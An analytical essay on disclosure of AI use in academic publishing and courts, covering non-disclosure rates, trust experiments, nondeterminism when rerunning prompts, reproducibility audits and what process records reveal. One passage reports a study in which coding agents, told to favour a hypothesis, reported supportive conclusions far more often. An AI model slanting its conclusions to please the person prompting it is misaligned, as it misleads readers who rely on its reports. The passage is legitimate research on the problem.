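He and Bu suggest that authors fear editors and reviewers will doubt their originality if they disclose AI use, and a 2026 Times Higher Education headline, *Fear of stigma blamed as 0.1 per cent of papers declare AI*, gives the same explanation. Counting disclosure statements can't test this explanation because it doesn't measure motives. Other evidence makes the fear look reasonable. In some experiments, people trusted work less after its author admitted using AI, and the British Journal for the Philosophy of Science warns authors that using AI to generate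 arguments makes rejection more likely.

The cancer journals more often rejected manuscripts with AI text before peer review, but this is weaker evidence. A detector identified the AI text afterward, so the editors may have rejected these papers for poor quality, whether or not they knew about the AI. Mohapatra and Pruthi point out that authors who disclose using AI for translation may also reveal to reviewers that they aren't native English speakers, and suggest hiding disclosures of language help during review.

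The Canadian figures suggest that removing the official penalty isn't enough to get people to disclose. The Federal Court received almost no declarations in 2024, despite its promise not to draw an adverse inference from one. Macintosh Zheng recommends that other courts make the same promise because some litigants may otherwise stay silent. But the promise doesn't bind opposing lawyers, and Crampton said the declaration was meant to let them pay closer attention to the citations and evidence, so a lawyer who declares AI use gives an opponent a reason to look for mistakes.

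Unclear thresholds for disclosure probably matter too. In *Author AI Disclosure in JAMA Network Journal Submissions*, a letter responding to the JAMA count, Mahajan questioned whether scientists had agreed on what appropriate AI use is. The researchers who did the count replied that authors may differ on which uses they should disclose. Mohapatra and Pruthi's respondents disagreed widely about the same tasks. Mohapatra and Pruthi also cite a survey of 777 researchers, which suggests that some people don't disclose because they have decided for themselves that their use was appropriate, or because they see AI as a normal tool.

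Still, uncertain authors don't always stay silent. Large numbers of ICLR authors disclosed copy-editing, although the survey respondents thought it rarely needed disclosing. Unsure authors may do whatever the form makes easiest, which at ICLR was to write a few sentences and at most journals is to not mention AI use.

Some people may not know the rule exists, which was one of Crampton's explanations for the missing declarations. Others may know that breaking it carries little risk. In June 2025 the Federal Court first ordered a lawyer to pay costs personally over undisclosed AI use, and the amount was $100. The court discovered the AI use through two fake citations, so a lawyer who used AI and checked the citations would probably have gone undetected. Crampton has since threatened larger awards and contempt proceedings.

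Bans seem to have a limited effect when people don't expect enforcement. At the cancer journals, detected AI text in peer reviewers' reports fell in late 2023, after the publisher prohibited reviewers from using AI, and then began rising again. Disclosure doesn't depend on fear of punishment, though. Mohapatra and Pruthi note that thousands of authors disclosed even though the conferences did not strictly enforce their disclosure policies.

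## What does a bare statement of AI use tell a reader about reliability?

A reader who sees "The authors used ChatGPT" can be fairly sure that AI had some part in the work. The sentence doesn't specify which part, and it gives little reason to think that anything in the paper is right or wrong. A reader can learn even less from a paper with no statement, because few people who use AI disclose it.

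### Papers without a statement

A reader who finds no statement of AI use in a paper learns almost nothing about whether AI was used. As an illustration based on He and Bu's estimates for leading journals in early 2025, suppose that 0.43 per cent of 10,000 papers disclose AI use and that AI use is 40 times as common as disclosure. Then 43 papers have a statement and about 1,720 used AI. If all 43 statements are true, the other 1,677 papers that used AI are among the 9,957 without a statement. So 16.8 per cent of the papers without a statement used AI, compared with 17.2 per cent of all papers.

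The ratio of 40 to 1 is rough, but a better estimate of AI use would hardly change the conclusion. If authors had used AI in half of 10,000 papers and disclosed it in 43, 49.8 per cent of the papers without a disclosure would be AI-assisted. The conclusion depends mainly on how many of the users disclose, so the table varies that number and keeps AI use at 1,720 papers in 10,000.

| AI users who disclose | Papers with a statement | Papers without one | Silent papers that used AI |
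|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 40 | 43 | 9,957 | 1,677 (16.8%) |
| 1 in 4 | 430 | 9,570 | 1,290 (13.5%) |
| 1 in 2 | 860 | 9,140 | 860 (9.4%) |
| 9 in 10 | 1,548 | 8,452 | 172 (2.0%) |

A missing disclosure is good evidence that no AI was used only at the high compliance rates near the bottom of the table. Even the cancer journals, which required disclosure, seem to have had a compliance rate of no more than one in four. The same problem affects the Northern District of Texas, where silence counts as certifying that no AI was used. A judge can punish a lawyer who used AI and didn't disclose it, but can't rely on silence unless most lawyers comply, and nobody seems to have measured whether they do.

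### Venues where nearly everyone discloses

Flags also become less useful when most people disclose. At ICLR 2026, 64 per cent of submissions had a statement. At a similar conference with 10,000 submissions and the rates Mohapatra and Pruthi found, 6,400 papers would disclose AI use. About 6,180 of those statements would mention editing, 1,030 code and 130 synthetic data. Someone who wanted to check AI-written code would have to start with all 6,400 papers if they had only flags, but with 1,030 if they had the authors' descriptions.

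ICLR has since made the section mandatory. Leysen, Daniëls and colleagues (2026), in *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers*, read the statements in 160 randomly chosen submissions to the 2027 conference, and none reported using no AI. A flag on every paper cannot help a reader choose between them. The descriptions can, because they varied a great deal. In 61 papers the AI had only helped with the text or with chores such as formatting and literature searches. In 37 it had also helped with code, and in another 37 it had contributed ideas, analysis or interpretation. In 24 it had done research work largely on its own, such as running experiments. (The remaining paper reported AI only as part of its method.)

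Some descriptions were too vague to sort properly. "Assist with writing this paper" could mean fixing the grammar or drafting all of it. Leysen and colleagues put such statements at the lowest level the words allowed, so the figure of 24 may be too low.

People may also stop noticing a label they see everywhere. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), a guide to running AI programming systems, raises this risk for teams that label nearly every code change as machine-generated. It also points out that labeling a change does not verify it.

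### From AI use to errors

A flag is evidence about errors only if AI-assisted work is wrong more often than other work, and even then it indicates only an average error rate. Suppose, for illustration, that 10 per cent of AI-assisted papers contain a serious error and 5 per cent of the others do. Among the 10,000 papers above, 586 would then contain one. Of these, 172 would be AI-assisted, and about four would be flagged. Anyone who checked only the flagged papers would miss nearly all the errors, including nearly all of those in AI-assisted work.

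That calculation also assumes that authors who disclose AI use make as many mistakes as authors who use it without saying so. Those who disclose may make fewer, because people who follow a journal's rules may also be more likely to check what the chatbot gave them. Or they may make more, if they disclosed because they relied heavily on AI. He and Bu did not check the papers for errors, so their count can't show whether either is true.

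### Does trust follow quality?

Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann, of the University of Arizona, ran 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants, and in every one disclosing AI use reduced trust. *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025) reports, for example, that students trusted a professor 16 per cent less when they learned that the professor graded with AI. Investors trusted firms 18 per cent less when their advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients trusted graphic designers 20 per cent less when the designers disclosed it.

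Trust fell even when people said they had used AI only for proofreading, or that a human had reviewed the output. According to the abstract of Schilke and Reimann's *The transparency dilemma*, it also made no difference whether disclosure was voluntary or compulsory. The loss of trust was smaller among people who liked technology and thought AI accurate, but it did not disappear.

Trust fell further when somebody else exposed the AI use than when the user disclosed it. Whether that is a reason to disclose depends on the odds of being caught. Suppose disclosure lowers a reader's trust in an author by 18 per cent and exposure lowers it by 30 per cent (the second figure is invented). An author who cared only about trust would do better to stay silent unless the chance of exposure were above 60 per cent. For someone who used AI to polish an introduction, that chance is probably far lower.

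The evidence suggests that disclosing AI use lowers readers' trust regardless of the quality of the work, and so doesn't help them judge it. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) cites three studies in which people rated identical text as less accurate when it had an AI label. In one of them, by Altay and Gilardi, the label made readers doubt news headlines whether the headlines were true or false, and whether a person or a machine had written them.

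Labels can also raise trust. Akpinar, Avula and colleagues (2026), in *LLM or Human?*, showed 69 people with machine learning experience abstracts of real papers in that field. Each abstract was the authors' original, a version edited by the model Llama 3.1 8B, or a version the model had written from the full paper. About half the participants were told which kind they were reading, and the rest had to guess. The guessers were right 35 times out of 98, about the same as chance.

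Participants rated their agreement with statements such as "The abstract is trustworthy" from −2 to 2. The average trust scores were:

| Version of the abstract | Readers who guessed | Readers who were told |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.38 | 0.78 |
| AI-edited | 0.28 | 0.83 |
| AI-written | 0.51 | 0.54 |

Readers who were told who wrote each abstract trusted the original and edited versions more than readers who guessed, but trusted the AI-written version about the same. Some of this gap may be chance, because the reported significance tests compare each average with the neutral midpoint, not the two groups with each other. When readers chose a favourite among the three versions of each paper's abstract, 55 per cent of those who knew the authorship chose the edited one, while those who guessed had no clear favourite. Both groups saw the same kinds of text, so the labels probably created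 much of that preference.

None of this shows that the trusted abstracts were more accurate. Participants saw only the title and abstract, and all three versions described the same research. The labels were more informative than a bare statement of AI use, because "a person wrote this and AI edited it" rules out the possibility that AI wrote everything. That may be why the results differ from Schilke and Reimann's, and it may also matter that Akpinar and colleagues' participants had all used language models.

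Whether readers use AI themselves seems to explain part of the disagreement between studies. In *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review*, Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026) had 447 Microsoft engineers each review the same four pieces of code, with randomly assigned labels indicating whether the author had used AI. Disclosing AI use lowered ratings of the author's competence by 0.07 standard deviations, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Gai and colleagues had earlier found a drop of 0.31 at a large Chinese technology company. Almost all of that drop came from reviewers who had not adopted AI themselves, whose ratings fell by 0.46, compared with 0.02 among those who had. At Microsoft, 97.8 per cent of the participants used AI to write code.

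So the same disclosure about the same code can hurt an author a good deal with one reviewer and not at all with another. The Microsoft engineers did respond to a different label, rating identical code as lower in quality, less readable and less secure when it was labelled as a junior engineer's work.

AI reviewers can also rate a paper differently because of its AI statement. Leysen and colleagues took 150 ICLR submissions, changed only the AI statement, and had six AI models rate the results. Statements that AI had helped with writing, code or research made no significant difference. When the statement said that AI had done all the work, every model gave lower ratings on average, and three of the six gave significantly lower ratings when it described an AI agent that had planned and run the experiments. Since only the statement changed, the quality of the papers can't explain the lower ratings.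 However, the experiment used only one wording for each level of AI use, so the models may have reacted to the wording rather than the level of use.

### More detail, less trust

*Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (Prajod, Cools and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that varied how much a disclosure revealed. Participants read short news articles that ChatGPT had either lightly edited or largely written. All of them first read four articles with no disclosure. One group then read articles with a single-line disclosure, such as "This article was largely generated with the help of an AI tool." The other group read articles with a paragraph listing the stages where AI had helped, a note that a human had reviewed the article, and an address for reporting errors.

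Readers scored each article for fairness, lack of bias and accuracy, up to a total of 15. The averages were 10.3 with no disclosure, 10.4 with a one-line disclosure and 9.9 with a detailed paragraph. Scores with the paragraph differed from the others by a statistically significant amount only for lifestyle articles. After the session without disclosures, 50 per cent said they would subscribe to the outlet, compared with 44 per cent after the one-line sessions and 28 per cent after the detailed ones. Yet 22 of the 34 participants said they preferred the detailed version.

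The articles rotated between the sessions, so the lower trust probably reflects the disclosure and not worse journalism. But the session without disclosures always came first, so the lower trust might also reflect fatigue or practice. The detailed version fell well short of process disclosure because it included no model name, prompts or outputs. No one seems to have tested how readers react to full process disclosure.

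Prajod and colleagues excluded six of their 40 participants from the analysis. In interviews, the six said they had not noticed or read the disclosure in at least one session, although the instructions told them to read it first. Ordinary readers get no such instruction and presumably miss disclosures more often.

### Do flags make people check?

No published study seems to have tested whether a bare statement of AI use makes journal referees, editors or judges check more carefully or find more errors. Leysen and colleagues did not know of any study that tested even whether such a statement changes a human referee's rating. The closest evidence comes from software, where researchers can plant bugs in a program and count how many of them people find.

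Tang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *A Study on Developer Behaviors for Validating and Repairing LLM-Generated Code*, gave 28 people from a university community three programs with faulty code from GitHub Copilot, an AI programming assistant, and told half of them that Copilot had written it. The informed group fixed an average of 57.7 per cent of the twelve bugs, compared with 44.6 per cent in the other group. It did better on eight bugs, equally well on three and worse on one. Its members also searched more and reported a heavier mental workload. Of the 14 people who weren't told, 11 said afterwards that they had not realised the code came from AI.

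This is the best evidence that a flag can help people find errors, but the study is small and the result is only just significant (p = 0.04). The informed group also used Copilot more often while fixing the bugs, which may explain some of the difference. Everyone in the study was asked to find and repair faults in programs they could run to see whether they worked, and a referee can't test a paper's argument that way.

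Experiments with professional engineers have been less encouraging. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues, 2026), 32 engineers reviewed code while a device tracked their eyes. People had written all the code, but labels attributed some passages to an AI tool. The engineers spent longer looking at the labelled passages, up to 60 per cent longer for complex code. Their eye movements were no finer-grained, which suggests that they read no more thoroughly. Khojah and colleagues planted faults in the code but did not count how many the engineers found, so we don't know whether the extra time helped them find more.

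The label in that experiment included the prompt that had supposedly produced the code, and 14 of the 32 engineers used the prompt, some as a requirement to test the code against. A bare statement of AI use doesn't include a prompt that a reviewer could compare with the code.

In a study by Butler and colleagues, Microsoft engineers left about as many comments on code with an AI label as on code without one, although three of the four code samples contained bugs. Some engineers may have overlooked the label, since only 28 of 238 pieces of written feedback on labelled code mentioned AI.

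Reviewers describe themselves as more cautious than this. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 239 software practitioners, most of whom said they start with less trust in AI-written changes and are more likely to withhold approval if they are still uncertain. The questionnaire asked about human and AI code side by side, which probably encouraged people to describe a difference.

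In Prajod and colleagues' experiment, news readers checked sources more often when AI use was disclosed. After each article, participants could spend a token to see its source. They did so for 31 per cent of articles without a disclosure, 42 per cent with a one-line disclosure and 46 per cent with a detailed paragraph. But only four participants gave AI use as a reason for checking, while 22 said they were interested in the topic. Because the articles without a disclosure came first, some of the increase may have come from participants getting used to the tokens. The check was also limited, since it showed only the source's logo and headline.

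Readers who make more effort also don't always use it to check facts. *Designed by Journalists, but Is It for Readers?* (2026), a position paper, argues that one-line notices let readers know that AI was involved but not how, so they scan the text for signs of it. Akpinar and colleagues saw something similar among readers who were guessing the authorship, who commented on phrasing that sounded robotic or foreign, while readers who knew the authorship asked for numbers and evidence. A notice that prompts readers to look for suspicious wording could leave them with less attention for the results.

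### The case for flags

A bare statement of AI use is easy to make honestly, even for an author who kept no prompts and can't remember which version of ChatGPT they used. Rules that require more detail exclude such authors or give them a reason to make it up.

A compulsory question may also make authors think, for example by reminding them that they never checked the references a chatbot suggested. This is plausible but apparently untested, and the 95 ICLR submissions with the same statement suggest that some authors answer without much thought.

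A flag requirement is more clearly useful after something has gone wrong. An author who hid their AI use can no longer say that nobody asked. They have broken a rule or made a false statement, and an editor or judge can act on that without proving that the AI caused any particular error, as Judge Kinkeade did in Dallas. This gives authors a reason to be honest, but only if they have a fair chance of being caught.

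The statement can also protect its author. Mohapatra and Pruthi point out that authors write it before any dispute begins, so it can serve as evidence if a detector later leads a conference to accuse them of breaking its rules. An author who declared light AI editing at submission is in a better position than one who first mentions it after the accusation. A statement of how the author used AI gives more protection than a bare "we used AI" flag, which is consistent with the accusation.

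The case for a bare statement of AI use is strongest between colleagues. A lawyer who receives an outline from another firm will usually assume that its author looked up the cases. False citations got into a brief against State Farm this way, because its drafters did not know that AI had produced the outline they were working from. "I used AI for this, please check the cases" would have taken a few seconds to write. In Tang and colleagues' experiment, which resembles this situation, most people who weren't told about the AI didn't suspect it, and those who were told fixed more bugs. The flag can also leave out details, because a colleague can ask which parts came from AI and whether anyone has checked them.

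## Can disclosed prompts be rerun to check the result?

Some journals and courts require people to disclose or keep their prompts, partly so that others can repeat the work. Rerunning a prompt often produces a similar answer in different words, and sometimes it is impossible because the company has withdrawn the model. Even a perfect match shows only that the model answers consistently, and the answer may still be wrong.

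### Why the same prompt can give a different answer

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each step it calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the software picks one, usually with some randomness, which the temperature setting controls. At a temperature of 0 the software always picks the most probable token, so the reply should be the same every time.

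Rerunning a disclosed prompt often can't check the result, because the same prompt can produce different text. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025), the AI company Thinking Machines Lab sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to the model Qwen3-235B 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

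The cause was rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. With three digits, 100 plus 0.4 rounds back to 100, and adding another 0.4 still leaves 100. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 100.8 rounds to 101. A provider processes many customers' requests in batches, and the size of the batch changes the order of the additions. Other customers' requests can therefore change which of two almost equally likely words the model picks, and the rest of the reply follows from that word.

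The number and type of chips also affect the output, according to *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*. The effect is larger in reasoning models because they write out long working before they answer, which gives an early difference more text in which to grow. *M-GATE* (2026), a test of models' language skills, found that some of these models don't accept a temperature of 0.

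Results can also differ because the model or its inputs have changed. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera (2026), in *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research*, warn that a name such as "GPT-5.5-chat-latest" points to whichever release is current, so the model behind it changes without notice. Companies retire old releases and may add hidden instructions to a chat page. A chatbot's replies depend on any web pages it finds that day, any files the user uploads, and what the user said earlier in the conversation.

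| Source of variation | Do the prompt and dated version fix it? | What else would help |
|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | No | Temperature 0 where the model allows it, or many runs |
| Server load and hardware | No | Special software on the author's own copy of a model |
| Silent updates | Yes, if the provider leaves dated releases alone | Saved replies |
| Retired model | No | An archived copy of the model |
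| Hidden instructions | No | The author's own copy of the model |
| Search results and changing files | No | Saved copies of the pages and files |
| Earlier turns | Only if the author discloses the whole conversation | A new chat for each question |

### Three answers in *Matter of Weber*

In the 2024 New York case *Matter of Weber*, the judge tried a rerun himself after an expert could not remember his Copilot prompt or say which sources Copilot had used. The expert, Charles Ranson, was estimating what a family trust had lost by keeping a Bahamas property. He assumed that the trustee could have sold it in 2004 and invested $250,000 in the Vanguard Balanced Index Fund, and he used Copilot to cross-check his calculations.

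In *Matter of Weber*, Judge Schopf (2024) asked Copilot what $250,000 invested in that fund at the end of 2004 would have been worth on 31 January 2021. On three court computers, it gave $949,070.97, $948,209.63 and a little more than $951,000. These answers could not test Ranson's work directly, since nobody knew what he had typed, but the first differed from his figure. Schopf conceded that the variations were not large, but thought that any variation called Copilot's reliability into question. He had already found Ranson's damages calculations unreliable for other reasons. For future cases, he held that AI-generated evidence should face a hearing on whether experts in the field generally accept the method.

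All three answers were within $3,000 of one another, but they appear to be roughly $115,000 too high, which is a bigger problem than the variation. The website Total Real Returns lists the fund's yearly returns with dividends reinvested. At those returns, $250,000 invested at the start of 2005 would have grown to about $833,000 by the end of 2020, one month before the date in the judge's question. Including all of 2021, when the fund gained 14.08 per cent, gives about $950,000, which is within 0.3 per cent of every answer. Copilot probably counted eleven months too many each time.

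That check needed the yearly returns and a calculator, but no prompt. Ranson's prompt would still have shown which dates and assumptions he gave Copilot. A post on the law professor Eric Goldman's blog, *Expert Witness Used Generative AI to Prepare His Report*, compares the prompt to a spreadsheet, which an expert would probably have to hand over so that the other side could check the numbers. The comparison is fair up to a point, but a prompt may contain only the question, without the formula and returns that a spreadsheet includes. The other side would also need Copilot's reply, including any working.

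### Thirty answers in *United States v. Deleon*

A month earlier, a federal appeals judge had published a much fuller record of a similar experiment. In *United States v. Deleon* (2024), a robber who pointed a gun at a cashier without touching him received a longer sentence because the trial court found that he had "physically restrained" the cashier. The appeals court decided the case on precedent, but Judge Newsom wrote separately about the phrase's ordinary meaning and whether chatbots could help establish it.

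Newsom asked Claude for the ordinary meaning twice and was worried to get slightly different answers. He later realised that he had asked the second time in the same chat, so the first exchange might have influenced the second answer. He then asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini the same question ten times each, opening a new chat every time. An appendix contains the question, the date and all 30 replies, and his footnotes name the models.

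The replies varied in length and in their examples. Every reply from ChatGPT and Claude referred to physical force, means or barriers. Gemini's replies didn't always use those words, but their examples, such as holding and tying, still involved bodily contact or an object. Newsom could not adjust the temperature in the free chat services, so one of his law clerks put the question to OpenAI's developer tool at temperature 0 and got much the same definition.

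A reader who doubts Newsom's summary can check it against the 30 replies. This is more useful than rerunning the prompts now, because the free chat services have moved to newer models. Newsom hoped that consistent answers would justify more confidence that a model was giving the "correct" response. Consistent answers do show that the first one did not come up by chance, but they are weaker evidence of how Americans use the phrase, since three models trained on much of the same text are likely to share mistakes.

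### Attempts to reproduce published studies

The most thorough audit of studies that used commercial models is *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance* (Angermeir, Amougou and colleagues, 2025), which examined 85 papers from two leading 2024 software engineering conferences.

| Stage | Papers |
|---|---|
| Examined | 85 |
| Used OpenAI's models | 69 |
| Of those, seemed to supply complete materials | 18 |
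| Could actually be run | 5 |
| Fully reproduced | 0 |
| Partly reproduced | 2 |
| Not reproduced | 3 |

Angermeir and colleagues repeated each of the five studies 15 or 30 times and counted a published figure as reproduced if it fell within the range that covered 95 per cent of their own results. One study reported that GPT-4 correctly translated 79.9 per cent of Python programs into other programming languages. In 15 reruns, the rate never rose above 56 per cent. The original paper didn't specify which release of GPT-4 it used, so the team had to choose one, and nobody can tell whether the rate fell because the model had changed or because they had picked a different release.

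Another study had found that adding certain information to a prompt improved the model's summaries of computer code. In the reruns, the additions still helped slightly with Java but made the summaries of Python and PHP worse. Part of that study could not be repeated because OpenAI had retired the model.

In one of the two partial successes, a study of software that reads system logs, 25 of 32 published figures fell within the rerun range and most of the others were close. That study had used a fixed, dated release of the model. In the other, a study of security flaws, about two-thirds of the results were reproduced, but partly because the reruns varied so much. The share of flagged programs that really were flawed ranged from 50 to 82 per cent across reruns, so almost any published figure for that measure would have fallen within the range.

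Missing or incomplete code and data were a bigger obstacle than missing prompts. Of the 85 papers, 50 reported their prompts or templates, but 35 of the 85 supplied no code or data and another 15 supplied too little to use. Eight didn't identify the model beyond a label such as "ChatGPT" or "LLM". Among the 18 papers that looked complete, the most common problems were missing files and unspecified versions of other software. Retired models affected five of the 18. The reruns cost less than $600 in OpenAI fees.

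Several of the papers carried a badge from the Association for Computing Machinery certifying that reviewers had found their materials reusable. A year later, half the materials with that badge no longer met its requirements. *Large Language Models for Software Engineering* (2025), a review of 640 papers, also found that badges don't guarantee anyone can run the work.

The audit covers one field and one company's models, and the auditors deliberately did not ask the original researchers for help. It also couldn't test OpenAI's promise that dated releases stay the same, because so few studies had named one. Still, a journal that required only the prompt would have made hardly any of these papers reproducible.

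### How repeatable are current models?

Models released since then can be very consistent when they choose from a short list of answers. *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* had models predict how real people would answer two survey questions, with ten runs for each person. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance-level agreement, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash scored at least 0.97 on both questions, while GPT-5.4-mini scored 0.77 on one and 0.60 on the other. In *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026), models graded material on 30 questions three times. Agreement between the runs was 0.92 for Claude Opus 4.7, 0.91 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 0.76 for GPT-5.

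Results vary more on longer tasks. *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI That De-identification Systems and Their Gold Standards* (2026) tested systems that remove identifying details from medical notes. With identical inputs and a temperature of 0, one system's accuracy score ranged from 0.890 to 0.942 across runs. It wrongly removed 116 harmless pieces of text in its best run and 327 in its worst.

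These differences matter only if they are large compared with the effect a study reports. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) tested whether models support clinical claims with exact quotations. In three identical rounds, GPT-5.4 scored 75.6, 81.3 and 78.5 on one measure, while Claude Sonnet 5 scored between 36.4 and 40.6. A single round was enough to show which model did better, but not to settle a three-point difference. The survey study's main conclusions also held whichever run its researchers used, even though GPT-5.4-mini often changed its prediction for the same person.

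### What an author can do

The surest way to make a result repeatable is to use an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download. The author can archive the exact copy, so no company can update or retire it. When Thinking Machines Lab changed the software so that batch size no longer affected the order of the sums, all 1,000 Feynman texts were identical. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes free software that does the same and runs about 34 per cent slower on average. The software also lets users set a seed, the starting number for the random choices, so they can repeat a reply even at a higher temperature. The author should also report the chips and software versions, since changing them can still change the answer.

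Authors who need a commercial model can't archive it, but they can save its replies, along with any web pages and files it used. They can also run the prompt many times and report how often the answers agreed. Suppose a researcher asks a model whether a clinical trial has a high or low risk of bias, and it answers "low". A reader who reruns the prompt and gets "high" can't tell which answer was the fluke, or whether the model has changed. A count from 20 runs would help a great deal:

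| Runs that answered "low" | Plausible range for how often the model answers "low" | Chance that two single runs disagree |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 21–100% | Unknown |
| 20 of 20 | 84–100% | Close to 0 |
| 19 of 20 | 76–99% | 10% |
| 14 of 20 | 48–85% | 42% |
| 11 of 20 | 34–74% | 50% |

The middle column gives 95 per cent confidence intervals. The last column assumes that the share in the 20 runs is exactly right, so for 14 of 20 it is 2 × 0.7 × 0.3, or 42 per cent. If the researcher reported 20 of 20 and a reader then gets "high" three times in a row, the model or its set-up has almost certainly changed. If the researcher reported 14 of 20, one "high" is unsurprising. At 11 of 20 the model's answer is close to a coin toss, and a person should assess the trial. A reader who had only the prompt could not tell these cases apart. The count is useful only if the researcher includes every run.

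For a whole dataset, Timoneda and Vallejo Vera propose counting a replication as successful if its result falls within a margin set in advance, such as two standard deviations either side of the original average. If 20 runs averaged 0.72 with a standard deviation of 0.01, a rerun that scored 0.71 would succeed and one that scored 0.65 would not. Readers can't calculate that margin from a paper that reports only a single score. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera also want papers to report the exact model version, prompt, settings, software and date of access, so the margin would supplement process disclosure.

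### Stable answers can be wrong

One of the models Timoneda and Vallejo Vera tested, the open-weight Gemma 4, classified political advertising three times and scored 0.5128, 0.5124 and 0.5144, where 1 would be perfect. Rerunning the prompt would probably confirm the result, but the labels would still be poor.

Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026), in *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, measured how often models repeat a wrong answer when a question is altered. They gave GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 finance questions with known answers, then asked each question again in altered forms, for example with the options reordered or the text translated. The models gave 2,014 wrong answers, and 60 per cent of those stayed the same or nearly the same across versions. Most of these never changed. The study did not rerun identical prompts, but a wrong answer that stays the same when the question is reworded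 would presumably also stay the same in an exact rerun.

By Zhang and colleagues' counts, consistent answers were still more reliable, with about 6 per cent wrong, compared with 34 per cent of inconsistent ones. An author with limited time should therefore check the inconsistent answers first, but checking only those would miss most of the errors.

Rerunning a prompt on a different model is only a limited check, because models tend to make mistakes on the same items. Zhang and colleagues compared the two models on 4,264 items and found that both were wrong on 282, when about 45 would be expected if their mistakes were unrelated. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera found a similar overlap among models that label political texts. They also found that the choice of measurement, such as which model labels the texts, can reverse the direction of a statistical relationship. A rerun with the original model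 would reproduce the direction it gave the first time.

They propose having experts label a sample of the texts and using those labels to correct the estimates. In the German survey study, GPT-4o's two runs agreed almost perfectly, and only the comparison with human codes revealed its mistakes.

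## What can a record of the work show that the finished text cannot?

A process record can show what the author gave the model, which prompts and models the author tried and dropped, which passages of the model's output the author left unedited, and which checks never happened. Even a careful reader of the finished text can only guess at these. Someone who reruns a disclosed prompt starts with the prompt the author chose to report.

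In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) measured how much a finished text leaves out. They asked two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, which write and run their own programs, to reproduce 72 numerical results from a 2014 study of immigration and support for welfare. Working from the published methods, the agents usually got a result's direction and significance right but matched only about 1 per cent of the results exactly. When they also had the original code, they matched essentially all of them. Much of the gap came from four decisions that neither the 2014 article nor its supplement mentions. One was how to treat people whose household income the survey had recorded as 999,996, its code for "no answer", because an analyst who missed that would have counted them as very rich.

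### Source material and leading instructions

A model can write a fluent summary of whatever pages it receives, so the summary rarely shows that half the file was missing, but a list of the inputs can. The client weighing a settlement, for example, could have seen from such a list that the medical records stopped before the second operation.

The prompt can show that the model answered a different question from the one the user meant. *How Do Analysts Understand and Verify AI-Assisted Data Analyses?* (Gu, Shang and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of an online seller who asks how many items bought in November were returned. The AI assistant counts units and answers five, but the seller wanted the number of different products, which was two. Someone who sees only the answer will assume it fits the question they had in mind.

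Prompts can also show that the author asked for a particular conclusion. Alizadeh and colleagues had each agent test 20 times whether immigration reduces support for social policy. In a second set of runs, they told the agents to choose the results that "most closely align with the hypothesis". Claude Code concluded that the data supported the hypothesis in 2 of the 20 runs without that instruction and 18 of the 20 runs with it. Its estimates hardly changed, but fewer of its plans stated in advance what would count as support, which left it free to decide afterwards. A reader of one of those 18 reports would find reasonable estimates and a confident conclusion, and could learn about the instruction only from the prompt.

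Codex went from 3 supportive conclusions to 5 under the same instruction, a difference that could easily be chance. Telling the agents that they believed in the hypothesis had little effect on either agent. A leading prompt is therefore a good reason to check the conclusion against the estimates, but it does not prove the conclusion wrong.

### How many attempts?

The finished text is least informative about how the researcher selected the reported result. Researchers usually call a result statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least as strong no more than 5 per cent of the time. A researcher might have a model label speeches as angry or calm, then test whether one party's speeches are angrier than another's. Even if the parties do not differ, the first prompt has a 5 per cent chance of producing a significant difference. If it doesn't, the researcher might reword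 the prompt and try again.

If the attempts are independent, the chance that all 20 find nothing is 0.95 to the power of 20, or about 36 per cent, which leaves a chance of about 64 per cent that at least one finds a difference that does not exist.

| Attempts | Chance of at least one false finding | Stricter cut-off that allows for the attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.05 |
| 3 | 14% | 0.017 |
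| 6 | 26% | 0.008 |
| 10 | 40% | 0.005 |
| 20 | 64% | 0.0025 |
| 50 | 92% | 0.001 |

The last column shows the simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, which divides 0.05 by the number of attempts. A result with a p-value of 0.03 (a 3 per cent chance of arising by luck) passes the usual test, but if it was the best of 20 attempts, it falls well short of the corrected threshold of 0.0025. A paper that reports only the winning prompt looks the same whether there was one attempt or 20, so the reader needs the number of attempts to apply the correction.

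Selective reporting can raise the false-positive rate substantially even when a researcher doesn't always pick the best result. In *Inference After Coding Agents*, Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026) simulate a selector that reports the best of six tests four times out of five and a random one otherwise. Their formula gives a false-positive rate of 22 per cent, only slightly below the 26 per cent in the table for always reporting the best.

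Unlike the attempts in this textbook case, attempts with a language model are not independent, because the model labels the same texts with every prompt. The model also makes mistakes, and if it mislabels one party's speeches more often than the other's, those errors alone can create a difference between the parties.

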